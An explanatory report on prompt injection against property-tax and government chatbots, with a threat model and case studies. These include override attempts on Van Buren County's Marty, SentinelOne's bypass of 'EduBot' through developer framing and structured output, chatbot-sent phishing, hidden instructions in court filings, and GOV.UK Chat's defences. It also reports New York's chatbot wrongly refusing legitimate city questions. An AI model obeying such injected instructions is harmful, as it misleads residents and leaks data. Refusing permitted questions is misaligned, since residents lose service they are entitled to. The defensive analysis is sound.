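# Prompt injection against property-tax and government-information chatbots: threat model and practical risks

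## How public-information assistants work and what prompt injection is

A public-information assistant is a chatbot that answers questions on one subject for one organisation, such as a county tax office or a government department. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives, so it can hold conversations that nobody scripted. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone supplies the model with text that makes it follow their instructions instead of the operator's.

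Local governments charge property tax on the assessed value of land and buildings. The tax suits these assistants well because rules on exemptions and due dates vary from place to place and callers tend to ask the same few questions. In August 2025, Cuyahoga County, Ohio, had a new assistant, CountyConnect, which answers the most common property-tax questions in more than 70 languages, according to Hoodline's *Cuyahoga County Unveils New Virtual Assistant and Accessibility Tool* (2025). The harm an attacker could do through such an assistant depends on which data and systems it can access.

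### One question, from chat window to log

Suppose a homeowner who has just turned 65 asks whether she has missed the deadline for the senior exemption and how much she still owes.

The model receives the system prompt before the user's message. This prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, which users do not see. County staff or their supplier wrote it once for every conversation, instructing the model to answer only questions about property tax, stay courteous, send disputes to the phone line, and give no legal advice.

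Next, the surrounding software searches a store of county documents, because the model will have learned little about this county's deadlines in training, and some of that will be out of date. The software turns her question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares it with the list stored for each passage, and copies the closest few passages into the text the model will read. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

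The passages contain the rule but not her balance. To get the balance, the model needs a tool, which is a function the operator lets it call, in this case an account lookup. The model writes a short structured request containing the function's name and a parcel number, and ordinary software runs the lookup and adds the result to the text. That software needs its own permission check to confirm that the parcel is hers, because an instruction in the system prompt can't replace one.

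The system prompt, the passages, the lookup result and the conversation so far make up the context, which is all the text the model reads before it answers. The model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The website shows the user the reply, sometimes after another program has checked it. A careful operator then logs the question, the passages, any tool call and the reply. If the reply is odd, that log entry may be the only record of what the model was responding to.

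### Instructions and data in one stream

The model receives the operator's instructions, extracts from the rules, a figure from the records and the user's question as a single sequence of tokens. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) attributes the weakness to the lack of any run-time separation between trusted instructions and untrusted content. As a result, the model may follow a sentence that reads like an instruction, wherever it appears in the input.

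Model makers try to restore a separation, mainly through the instruction hierarchy, which Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) describe in *When AI Meets the Web*. The maker labels each part of the context by its origin and trains the model to give the developer's messages more authority than users' messages, retrieved pages and tool results. Models resist injection better when an application keeps those labels intact. But the labels are themselves part of the text the model processes, and training makes the model likely to follow the hierarchy without guaranteeing that it will.

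David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post of 8 December 2025, that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. He compares it with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. For example, a website may have a box for a parcel number, and careless code may paste whatever the visitor types into a database command. A visitor who adds a fragment of database language after the number can change the command, and may get back every record instead of one. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets that text as a command.

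A language model has no such blank. Inside it, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". He argues that current research, which includes detecting injection attempts, training models to rank instructions above data, and marking the data as data, tries to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. He prefers to describe the model as a confused deputy, a program with more privileges than the attacker, who persuades it to use them on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable", so designers can only reduce the chance of an attack and the damage it would do, and decide against using a model where the remaining risk is too high.

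This argument rests on how present models work. David C says that *current* models enforce no boundary and that it is "very possible" nobody will ever close the gap completely. CyberScoop's headline, *UK cyber agency warns LLMs will always be vulnerable to prompt injection*, turned this into "always", though the article is right that independent researchers and some AI companies have been saying much the same. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a group that includes Microsoft's security response centre, still describes injection through documents and web pages as widely considered the foremost security threat to AI agents, meaning models that act through tools.

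Chang and colleagues also give what may be a better reason for pessimism than the token stream, which is that whether a sentence is a legitimate command depends on what the user asked for. If a document says "Send the completed report to the address below," that sentence is content when the user wants a summary and a command when the user wants the agent to carry out the document's instructions. No filter that looks at the sentence alone can get both cases right. The same problem arises in the homeowner's chat window, where she may well type "answer in Spanish" or "leave out the legal references" and the county wants the model to comply. Unlike a database, which never has to execute commands typed into the parcel-number box, an assistant has to follow some instructions from the question box and refuse others.

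### Direct and indirect injection, and three things that resemble them

In direct injection, the person using the assistant types or sends the hostile text. In indirect injection, somebody places it in a page, form or document that the assistant reads later, possibly on behalf of someone else. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) uses one name for both, while Chang and colleagues study only the indirect kind and treat the user's words as the task. The distinction is useful for a public body because it usually determines who receives the bad answer.

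An attacker who types instructions into the chat changes only the answers in their own conversation. If a visitor gets the county's assistant to say that property tax no longer exists, only that visitor sees the claim. Text planted in the assistant's source documents can reach more people. Ahmed and colleagues point out that a single poisoned document affects every user whose question retrieves it, and that its author never has to open the chat window. A false due date in the county's document store would reach each resident who asked about due dates, and it would appear to come from the county.

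The rule has exceptions, which come from what the assistant can send. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes how Inti De Ceukelaire, a researcher at the security firm Intigriti, earned over 50,000 US dollars in rewards for reporting flaws in customer-service chatbots. Many of these chatbots will email a customer a transcript of the conversation, but some did not properly check who was asking. De Ceukelaire forged the sender's address on an email so that the chatbot treated him as a genuine customer. He then typed a simple instruction that got it to write a phishing message (a fraudulent email posing as a trusted sender) and send it to somebody else from the company's own address. A tax office's address would be more useful to a scammer than most.

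In another exception, the user who enters the injected text is the victim. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an attacker who tricks a customer into pasting prepared text into a chatbot, which then looks up the customer's data and leaks it through a link or through an image whose web address contains the data. This is direct injection by the definition above, because the user sent the text.

A *jailbreak* looks similar to prompt injection from the outside, and many people use the terms interchangeably. Kaya and colleagues distinguish them by the parties involved. A jailbreak involves the model's maker and a user who wants to get round the maker's safeguards. Prompt injection also involves the organisation that built the application, whose instructions the attacker displaces. An injected instruction can therefore be harmless by the maker's standards, as in Kaya and colleagues' example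 of an order to print the number 10. An order to give the wrong month for a tax deadline is similar, because no model maker has a safeguard against naming a month. UK official documents use "jailbreak" more loosely, for any output outside the intended use, so their jailbreak counts may include many cases that Kaya and colleagues would exclude.

Chatbots can also give wrong answers without any attacker. In Hall County, Georgia, according to AccessWDUN's *Hall Tax Commissioner warns county’s AI tool could provide inaccurate information*, the Tax Commissioner's Office told residents that the county government's new chatbot had given some users inaccurate information on motor vehicle and property tax. The chatbot searched only the website that the county manages, but the commissioner is a separately established officer whose office keeps its tax information on her own website. The office was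 recommending a competing chatbot, and the article gives no example of a wrong answer, so it is hard to say how bad the problem was. The cause is fairly clear, though, because the chatbot could not read the pages it most needed. A resident who misses a deadline because of such an error is as badly off as one misled by an attacker. The operator would fix this kind of error by adding documents, and an injection by finding and removing the attacker's text. A log of the retrieved passages will show which fix is needed.

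Finally, criminals use AI models to break into government systems and steal data, including tax data. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, reported one such case in Mexico. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the intruder prompted Claude, in Spanish, to act as an elite hacker, find weaknesses in government networks and write scripts to exploit them. The intruder stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* instead describes a small group of attackers, nine affected agencies and the use of a second model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The attackers used their own AI tools against the agencies' networks. Of the attacks described above, this most closely resembles a jailbreak, since the attackers had to get around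 Anthropic's safeguards. Restricting a tax office's own assistant to tax questions would not have prevented it.

### Three questions for any assistant

A threat model should cover what the assistant can read, who can write text that it reads, and what it can do. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) similarly warns people who connect tools to a model that an attacker can steal data from a system that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally.

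If the homeowner's assistant can read only the county's published pages, an attacker gains nothing from them that isn't already on the website. The only hidden text is the system prompt, which is worth stealing if the operator has put a password or an internal rule in it. With the account lookup, the assistant can also read balances and perhaps names and postal addresses, for one parcel at a time or for all of them, depending on how the county built the tool.

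Anyone who can open the chat window can put text in front of the model, so direct injection is always possible. The remaining risk depends on who writes the documents in the store. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues rate the risk as low when a company's own staff wrote everything in it, partly because the company could presumably find out which employee had planted something. That reasoning no longer applies once outsiders contribute. Kaya and colleagues found that about 13% of the e-commerce sites they sampled had already exposed their chatbots to third-party content such as customer reviews, because the tool that copied the site's pages into the store did not separate the shop's text from the public's. A county's nearest equivalents would be comments on a public hearing, evidence that owners upload with an appeal, and anything from a live web search. Chang and colleagues add that a "trusted"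 label records a policy decision about a source and does not guarantee that its content is safe; an insider's email can contain the same malicious instruction as a stranger's.

On the third question, an assistant that files forms or sends notifications can clearly take actions, but one that only answers questions may also leak data if the web page displays links or images from its replies. A browser that fetches an image from an attacker's server sends that server whatever the address contains. David C's rule of thumb for tools is to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to them. He also passes on a design principle from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should be reduced to that party's. A county that followed this principle would give an assistant talking to an anonymous visitor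 no more access than that visitor has to the website.

The three questions cover more attacks than Willison's combination, which concerns the theft of a victim's data by an attacker who is elsewhere and needs a channel to get it out. An attacker who is using the chatbot himself and can make the account lookup return a neighbour's record needs no such channel, because he reads the reply. Someone who wants residents to believe a false deadline needs no private data, only a way to change what is in the document store.

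### Attackers and the people they harm

Ahmed and colleagues assume an outsider who cannot access the model's internals and does not know the system prompt, but can infer some of it by probing. This outsider uses the same chat window as everyone else and can try as often as they like. In a public service, people with very different aims fit that description.

Some users are curious whether they can make a tax assistant write a poem or recite its instructions. They use some of the county's computing time and do little other harm, although their attempts fill the log that staff would search for more serious attacks. Political pranksters want an audience. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a "screenshot attack", in which a user gets the system to say something off-topic, funny or disparaging about its owner and publishes the picture. The system shows the answer only to the attacker, who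 can publish it without the messages that produced it. This harms the office, and perhaps slightly harms the tax system if people stop taking the county's answers seriously.

For fraudsters seeking a decision or a payment, the useful target is often the official who relies on a model's summary. Courts have already seen such attempts. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) reports that lawyers in Brazil put a line in a petition telling the court's AI system to contest it only superficially, which the system flagged and blocked. In Connecticut, a litigant without a lawyer hid white text in his filings asking any AI reviewer to agree with him. The court said it did not use AI to review filings, but still revoked his electronic filing privileges. A property owner appealing a valuation has the same motive and submits the same kind of document. If the injection works, the official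 signs a decision based on a false summary, and other taxpayers make up the difference.

Data thieves want records or accounts. Madgula (2026), in *Are Chatbots A Backdoor To The Next Big Hack?*, reports that attackers hijacked several high-profile Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant in the first week of June 2026. This is a press account and can't support much on its own, but it describes how a support assistant with power over accounts can harm people who have never used the chat.

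### Four ways to keep an assistant to its subject

Operators usually respond to these concerns by saying that the assistant only handles property tax questions. That can mean any of four things, and each presents an attacker with a different obstacle.

The simplest way to keep a chatbot on topic is an instruction in the system prompt to discuss nothing else. The model receives this instruction in the same input as the attacker's text, and it works only as long as the model follows it. Models differ a good deal in how reliably they do, and disguising an off-topic question can get around the instruction. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) found that the open-weight model Qwen-3 235B refused 99% of plainly off-topic questions but only 29% of those reworded to look on-topic.

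A filter is a separate program that checks the question before the model sees it, or the answer before the user does, so an attacker has to get past both the filter and the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out a weakness in filters that sort questions by topic. Such a filter makes one yes-or-no decision about a whole message, so a visitor can get an unrelated request through by putting it in the same message as a real tax question. An attack that stays on topic, such as a request for somebody else's tax bill, can also pass a topic filter. A filter that is itself a language model is open to injection too.

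The operator can also limit the document store to the office's own pages. The main security benefit is that fewer people can write what the model reads, which is the second of the three questions. This does much less to restrict the model's answers, because the model can still use what it learned in training to write the poem. Limiting the store can also exclude documents that residents need, as Hall County found.

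Limiting the model's tools is a different sort of restriction, because software outside the model enforces it. If the operator never connected an account lookup, no wording can make the model perform one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues take this idea furthest in their action-selector pattern. The model only matches the request to an action on a fixed list, such as linking to the customer's last order or the password page, and receives no result back. An attacker who fully controls the model can then only choose from that list, as any customer could. This design makes an assistant less flexible, so it could send the homeowner to the exemption page but could not explain why she missed the deadline.

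### Smaller target, or general model with a narrow instruction

Some people who build or buy these assistants expect a narrow one to be a smaller target. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, but argue that agents for a single application can be made secure by design. Danny Werfel, who headed the US Internal Revenue Service until January 2025, makes a similar argument about tax offices. In The Tax Adviser's *A risk framework for AI use in tax administration and preparation*, he lists prompt injection among 20 risks and starts the assessment with scope, noting that a chatbot authorised only for filing deadlines carries different risks from one that answers questions about eligibility for credits. He recommends that an office start with low-stakes factual queries and widen the scope only after checking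 the accuracy of the answers.

The other expectation is that the assistant is narrow mostly in name. It runs on the same general model that writes code and poems for other users, and only one paragraph of instructions makes it a tax assistant. The model reads those instructions in the same stream as the attacker's text. The Qwen result is what one would expect from this design.

The two expectations conflict less than they seem to, because the people who hold them often have different restrictions in mind. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their argument on limits that software enforces. They consider a booking assistant vulnerable to all kinds of prompt injection if it has free access to calendars and service providers and only a system prompt confines it to booking. It is still unclear how much protection each restriction gives in practice, and whether an assistant that strays off topic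 does any harm when it has no records to read and no tools to misuse. If the first expectation is right, the damage should depend on the records and tools the assistant can use, and an off-topic answer from a deadlines-only assistant should be an embarrassment at most. If the second is right, some of the protection that an office attributes to an assistant's narrow scope should disappear as soon as somebody rewords a question.

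Either way, the answer holds only for the assistant as it was when someone assessed it. Werfel's register has an entry for scope creep, in which a system quietly expands beyond its approved use without a matching change in controls. If a county adds an account lookup to an assistant it launched last year to answer questions about deadlines, the answers to two of the three questions change, even though the chat window looks the same.

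## Van Buren County's chatbot: overriding an assistant's instructions

*Marty AI*, a jokey post by staff on the website of Van Buren County in south-west Michigan, describes two attempts to make the county's chatbot misbehave. The chatbot, Marty, is on the county's main website, and residents are invited to ask it about services, permits and paying property taxes. The post is the county's own account, written partly to reassure, and it includes no transcript.

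The first visitor kept to property tax, asking how to avoid paying it, whether taking the roof off the house would help, and what else to hide before the assessor arrived. Marty answered that fraud is illegal and pointed to hardship programmes, payment plans and appeals. The visitor then claimed that Marty had just helped with a fraud, perhaps hoping to screenshot an admission, and Marty denied it.

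A topic limit would not have stopped that conversation, since nearly every question was about property tax. The refusals may have come as much from the model maker's safeguards as from anything the county wrote. A cruder filter would have done some harm, because a resident who qualifies for a hardship programme might also ask how to avoid paying taxes.

The second visitor, who may have been the same person as the first, told Marty to ignore its rules, reveal its training data and write Python code. Marty produced what the county calls "a bit of syntax". The county doesn't say how much code that was or how the visitor got it, and doesn't mention Marty revealing anything else.

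The post has no date, but Van Buren County lists it between an item of 29 September 2025 and one of 3 October. Van Buren County's *Digital Innovation Task Force Meeting (9/25/25)* (2025) gives a slightly different version, in which somebody had recently tried to jailbreak Marty and Marty refused. This could be an earlier attempt. If it is the same one, the post is better evidence, because the county admits to the code there and because, according to Van Buren County's *Digital Innovation Task Force* page, AI writes the meeting summaries from recordings, with minor edits by staff.

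### What Marty could read

Van Buren County says it trained Marty on the information on its website. "Trained" probably means that Marty retrieves text from those pages, though the county doesn't explain. Either way, a visitor who extracted Marty's "training data" would mostly have got public web pages. A separate assistant, MapBuddy, handles questions about land parcels. In September 2025 Marty could not look up court dockets or the list of jail inmates, though residents often asked about them, and told people to look for themselves. The county's descriptions don't mention Marty having access to anyone's tax account.

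Marty was about as safe as a public chatbot can be on all three questions of the threat model. It read public pages, which county staff presumably wrote, and it replied to the person typing.

The county plans to connect Marty to more data. The September notes describe a "Marty 2.0" with a direct connection to court dockets and inmate rosters. Van Buren County's *From Dugouts to Data Lakes* (2025), notes from a month later, describes the task force's plan for a public store of county data, refreshed daily, to supply Marty and other AI systems. It would hold parcels, addresses, floodplains and public-safety data "light on personal data". All of this may already be public, in which case an attacker would still steal nothing. But an assistant with access to inmate rosters can name the wrong person, and a visitor who can override its instructions could make a county website state that a neighbour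 is in jail. The Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026) calls prompt injection a likely growing threat to state and local governments, and is mostly concerned with stolen information and unauthorised access to networks. That warning barely applied to Marty in 2025, but it will apply more with each system the county connects.

### The fixes and the banned phrase

Within hours, staff had tightened Marty's rules. They instructed it to stop giving programming advice and to stop playing along with requests to imagine being a different bot. They also banned the phrase "prompt injection", with a joking exception for medical procedures.

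The ban is the weakest of these measures because an attacker has no reason to say "prompt injection." Someone who wants code can ask for it without using the term. The ban will stop a visitor who asks Marty about prompt injection by name or pastes in text from an article about it, and it may discourage a few copycats. It will also stop a resident who has read about these attacks and reasonably wants to know whether the county's chatbot is safe.

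How well the ban works even against the phrase itself depends on where staff put it, and the county doesn't say. If separate software looks for the words, visitors can't disable it with a prompt, but small spelling changes may get past it. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026), which proposes defences for government chatbots, cites research by the security company Mindgard in which simple character changes achieved up to 100% evasion against six popular guardrail systems. Putting blank characters between letters defeated a filter made by Meta. If staff instead added the ban to the system prompt, the model may recognise a misspelling or a paraphrase, but the ban is then part of the instructions that the second visitor asked the model to ignore.

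The other two rules have more substance because they address what the visitor wanted, but they still only list things that went wrong that week. The county adds that Marty will no longer write recipes or manifestos either, and such a list can grow with each incident. For code, a software filter would be more reliable. A county chatbot rarely needs to produce code, so ordinary software could check each reply and withhold any that contains it, whatever the visitor had told the model.

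A test of another government's assistant suggests that code is a good place for such a check. *Breaking the Black Box*, by the security company SentinelOne, describes the company's attack on a chatbot that a government office had set up to answer residents' questions about education and refuse everything else. SentinelOne calls the chatbot "EduBot" to protect the client. The testers could see only EduBot's replies.

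EduBot's topic limit held against the obvious attempts: a plain command to take on another job, a request framed as role-play, a claim that a teacher needed the material for a civics class, and attempts in Arabic as well as English. The limit failed when the testers posed as software developers and asked for the answer as structured data instead of prose. In that form, EduBot produced web code for a button linking to an invented malicious address. It also converted a threatening sentence into an encoding that a word filter could not read. By combining the two methods, the testers got it to output what they took to be its system prompt.

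According to SentinelOne, a filter that judged the purpose of each question let the request through as harmless development work, and the check on replies then failed to look inside the code. This is plausible, but the testers inferred it from outside the system. They don't say how many attempts they made, and the company sells protection for this kind of system. Still, EduBot and Marty failed in the same way, keeping to their subject fairly well in conversation but straying from it when the visitor asked for machine-readable output.

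### What the visitor gets out of it

The first benefit of an override is free use of a language model at public expense. For Marty this expense is normally tiny. The county estimated about 10,000 conversations a year, and staff reported in Van Buren County's *Digital Innovation Task Force Meeting* (2026) that Marty's annual electricity use is roughly that of an efficient household dishwasher. Even if off-topic visitors doubled the traffic, the added electricity use would be small. Suppliers also usually charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes, so someone who set a program to send requests all night could run up a larger bill. A cap on requests per visitor would limit that more reliably than an instruction about topics. The county's figures don't show how many of the 10,000 conversations strayed from county business, but few people are likely to need Marty for other topics when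 free chatbots are readily available.

The second risk is an embarrassing screenshot. The county rightly points out that it logs every interaction, so staff could check a cropped screenshot against the whole exchange. But the log helps only with people who read the correction, and publishing extracts could expose private information, because residents will have typed their own affairs into the same chat window. The log is probably the only place where a system like Marty accumulates private information. An override cannot reach it unless the operator lets the model read past conversations.

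The log can also carry an attack to staff. In TechTarget's *Prompt injection attacks*, Joshua Wright, a penetration tester (someone organisations pay to break into their systems), describes putting a small script in the address field of a magazine subscription card. He reasoned that an employee would eventually open the data in a web page and that the browser would run the script. A chat log that staff read in a browser has the same weakness if the page runs code from the conversation instead of displaying it as text. Output like EduBot's button is only a link to an address the attacker supplied when it appears in his own window, but it could matter in a log that staff open.

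The third thing an attacker can obtain is the system prompt. If the testers recovered EduBot's correctly, it told the model to answer only city residents, give out no personal information, and answer questions about how it worked as though a child had asked them. The testers had no original to compare this with, and a model can make up convincing instructions. But earlier in the test EduBot had answered a question about its workings as if speaking to a child, so at least part of the leak was probably genuine. The leaked text contained no password. The city would be a little embarrassed if residents learned how it had told the chatbot to talk to them, and the next attacker would know which rules to work around.

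The testers' requests for student data failed. EduBot replied that it didn't have the information, whereas it had said it wouldn't help with other requests. SentinelOne interprets this as a sign that the model never had access to the data, which it calls a strong architectural defence. A chatbot's statements about what data it holds are weak evidence, but the office could check the document store. If SentinelOne is right, this was the only limit that the testers could not have bypassed by posing as developers.

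### The one-dollar car

Finally, a visitor can extract a promise from a chatbot. In 2023 Chris Bakke got a car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. He first told the chatbot to agree with whatever the customer said and to end each reply by declaring the offer legally binding, in wording he supplied. Then he said that he wanted the car and could pay a dollar.

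At the time, Wright thought the trick was funny but was unimpressed. He did not believe a dealership would honour the offer, and the trick affected only one chat session. He has since become much more worried about prompt injection, because some chatbots run code on a company's server or read its email. He does not suggest that promises obtained by tricking a chatbot are worth any more than before.

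At a tax office the equivalent would be a reply confirming that the visitor owes nothing. Whether the visitor could rely on that reply depends on whether an organisation must stand by what its chatbot tells people. The best-known ruling on this, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal and concerns an honest customer. Jake Moffatt booked a flight after a grandmother's death, and Air Canada's chatbot suggested that he could apply for the bereavement fare afterwards. Airline employees later told him that he could not. According to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*, the tribunal said the airline was suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

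The tribunal found for Moffatt. It held that the airline owed a duty of care to people who used the chatbot and had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, according to Mondaq's *Airline Ordered to Compensate a BC Man*. It awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars, roughly the difference between the two fares, for negligent misrepresentation. Such a claim requires the customer to have reasonably relied on what the company said. Moffatt asked a real question and spent money based on the answer. Bakke would have difficulty showing reliance because he wrote the answer himself. A taxpayer who had instructed the chatbot to declare the bill settled would have the same difficulty, and the office's log would show the instruction. Apart from the screenshot, an engineered promise is therefore worth very little to the person who engineers it.

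### Whether a public body is bound

An honest resident whom a chatbot misleads about an exemption could well still owe the tax, and could hope for leniency only over the penalty. Patil overstates the Air Canada case in writing that it established a legal precedent that organisations are liable for their chatbots' advice. Business Law Today acknowledges that it is not a court decision, although it thinks companies should learn from it, and the defendant was an airline. An airline can choose to refund a fare, but a statute determines what a property owner owes, and officials generally cannot change that by giving bad advice. In Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond (1990), the US Supreme Court refused a former Navy welder benefits that the law did not allow him, even though a government office had given him wrong information about the rules. That case concerned federal money and human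 advisers, however, and state and local property-tax rules vary. Neither ruling settles how a court would treat a county's chatbot.

*Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (The Markup, 2024) reports that Kevin Kim, New York's commissioner for small business services, raised the Air Canada case on a panel about the city's chatbot. "That can't happen to government," he said. He seems to have meant this as a standard to meet, since he added that government could not risk losing that kind of trust even once. By the time the article appeared, reporters had caught the chatbot giving business owners advice that would have led them to break the law.

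### Wrong answers that needed no attacker

The chatbot was part of MyCity, a large overhaul of New York's online services. When it launched in autumn 2023, the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan* (2023) promised "actionable and trusted information" from more than 2,000 city web pages for businesses. A limited set of documents like this ought to keep an assistant on its subject. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) describes the answers reporters got in 2024 by asking ordinary questions. According to those answers, an employer could take a cut of workers' tips, a landlord could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers, and a shop could refuse cash, all of which are illegal in New York. The chatbot also could not give the correct minimum wage.

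Patil lists MyCity among the real consequences of security weaknesses in government chatbots, but nobody had attacked it. This affects what a city does next, because filters against hostile users would have let all of those questions through.

The city improved some of the chatbot's answers, added a warning not to use them as legal or professional advice, and appeared to narrow the range of questions it would answer. Such a warning shifts the risk of a wrong answer to residents, who are usually less able than the city to check it. The tribunal in Moffatt reasoned that a customer need not compare one part of a company's website with another, which is in tension with relying on such warnings.

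The narrowing may have brought errors of its own. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes the chatbot refusing questions about rubbish collection, business licences and cash assistance because its knowledge was supposedly limited to New York City government topics, although all three are such topics. When the auditors repeated the question about business rubbish word for word, they got a detailed answer. Writing "nyc" for "NYC" or changing the word order could also change the result, and the auditors thought the sensitivity to word order might disadvantage people with learning disabilities or for whom English is a second language. The audit can't show whether the stricter limits caused the refusals, but it does show that a topic limit can block legitimate questions, a failure people are unlikely to publicise.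 Van Buren County tightened Marty's limits within hours but doesn't say whether it then tested Marty again on ordinary questions.

The technology office claimed that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate every week, but the auditors recalculated the rate over all the questions asked and got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. They noted that the office had also left out answers it classed as having "room for improvement". Of 70 people who rated an answer in July and August, 50 rated it badly. The office instead divided the complaints by all the questions, which put negative feedback at about 2.25%. Most people never rate an answer, so neither figure is a good measure of how often the chatbot was wrong. As far as anyone knows, the two people who misused Marty misled nobody. But even at 95% accuracy, the chatbot would have given about 110 bad answers to the 2,200 or so questions from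 those two months, most of them presumably to people who wanted to follow the rules.

The auditors recommended structured adversarial testing of the chatbot to find wrong and inconsistent answers as well as security flaws. The office disagreed, saying it already did this, and supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test.

Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable", put its cost at around half a million dollars, and cited it as an example of waste in a budget with a $12 billion gap. The city had taken it down by 4 February, and City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) confirmed in July that it was gone. The article also reports that a law passed in 2025 requires the city to open an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which would take public complaints about automated tools and arrange corrections. The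 office was due by June 2026, but City & State found no sign that it existed.

In May 2026, the Tax Commissioner's Office in Hall County, Georgia, warned residents about the county government's new chatbot, which could not see the commissioner's own pages. The office complained that nobody had told it the chatbot was coming or given it a chance to test the answers, according to AccessWDUN. It warned that some answers could conflict with state law, and that a wrong one could lead to a missed deadline, a penalty or a delay. The office is not a neutral judge, because it has its own chatbot, which it says it audits regularly. In Moffatt's case, Air Canada both ran the chatbot and set the fare, but a Hall County resident could get the wrong date from the county government and then be penalized by the commissioner, who had warned people not to ask there.

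## GOV.UK Chat: an assistant kept away from personal data

Before any member of the public used GOV.UK Chat, the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) removed pages containing personal data from the documents the chatbot could search. GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes that first version, which GDS opened to 1,000 invited users. GDS runs GOV.UK, the national government's guidance website, and anyone who signs in to the GOV.UK app can now use the chatbot.

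The chatbot covers all of that guidance, from income tax to driving licences, so telling it to stay on topic rules out much less than it did for Marty. A request for another person's tax record would be on a permitted topic, but it would fail because the chatbot has no access to the record.

The fullest account of the design is *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record released on 7 October 2025 by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), GDS's parent department. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), a post by GDS's engineers, adds some of the reasoning.

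### The models behind each version

The first version used OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-16k. For the public web pilot, which began in November 2024, GDS planned to have an OpenAI model write the answers (*Pilot Technical Architecture*, 2024) and chose OpenAI's GPT-4o to check them (*Output guardrails*, 2024). By July 2025 GDS had switched to Anthropic's Claude for writing answers (*Use Anthropic SDK for Anthropic models*, 2025). The version GDS tested in the app that autumn used Claude Sonnet 4, and a smaller Amazon model, Titan, turned questions and passages into numbers for the search.

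The model GOV.UK Chat uses now is less certain. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) names only "Claude models" and explains that GDS built the system so that it can swap in new ones. The current model may therefore be newer than the one in the transparency record and the one the security testers attacked.

The first version sent users' questions to OpenAI's service. The later version uses Claude, which runs inside an Amazon cloud account that GDS controls, and GDS states that Anthropic cannot see what users type.

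### What the assistant can search

GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages. Software uses each page's labels to remove every document of a type likely to contain personal data, along with some that are poorly suited to a chatbot. About 100,000 pages remained in October 2025, and GDS put the figure at 80,000 in May 2026. The software then splits the remaining pages into about 700,000 passages.

If an attacker defeats every instruction and check, he can make the model print any passage in the store, but all of them are already on the public website. Unlike telling a model to keep data secret, removing the data limits the loss however the model behaves. The attacker's prompts can't change the filter either, because it ran before the attack.

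The pages that the filter removes are also public, though, so removing them does little to keep secrets. It mainly protects the people named on them, because a chatbot that could search those pages would make it easy to collect what the government has published about someone. The filter works by document type, so names on pages of a permitted type still get through. The main protection against data theft is that GDS never connected the assistant to anything private. According to GDS's privacy notice, *GOV.UK Chat*, the assistant cannot reach other departments' services, such as Universal Credit (the main working-age benefit), or the details people enter in passport applications.

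The threat model's second question is who can write what the assistant reads, and here it is government departments. GOV.UK's publishing system sends each new or changed page to the store almost at once, so a wrong date and its correction both reach the chatbot quickly. An outsider would need a publisher's account to plant text there. Anyone with one could put false guidance on GOV.UK itself, which would mislead far more people than the chatbot would, though text hidden from human readers might go unnoticed for longer.

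### What happens to a question

A self-employed plumber might tell the chatbot that he left some cash jobs off a tax return two years ago and ask what he should do.

Ordinary software first checks his message for the usual formats of phone numbers, email addresses and payment card numbers. If it finds one, it rejects the question, tells him so, and does not store it. His message contains none, so it passes. This check barely hinders an attacker, who has no reason to type a card number. It protects users from their own carelessness and keeps some personal data out of the records. No wording can make the software relax the rule, but it recognises only formats, so a phone number spelled out in words would probably pass.

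A language model then checks whether the question is a jailbreak attempt. According to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, GDS's developer documentation, the model looks for attempts to break the system's rules or expose its prompts, and returns only a pass or a fail. If the software accepts only those two values, even an attacker who completely fools this model gains only a pass. The same text must still fool the model that writes the answer.

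The assistant also sorts questions by what the user wants. GDS gives the model a fixed list of response strategies and lets it pick one, such as returning a greeting or pointing users who ask for personal advice to somewhere more suitable. This looks like the action-selector pattern that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend, in which an attacker who controls the model can only choose from a list. But one strategy on GDS's list is to answer the question from GOV.UK content, and the model writes that answer as free text. An attacker whose request passes for a genuine question about guidance can therefore use a model that can write anything.

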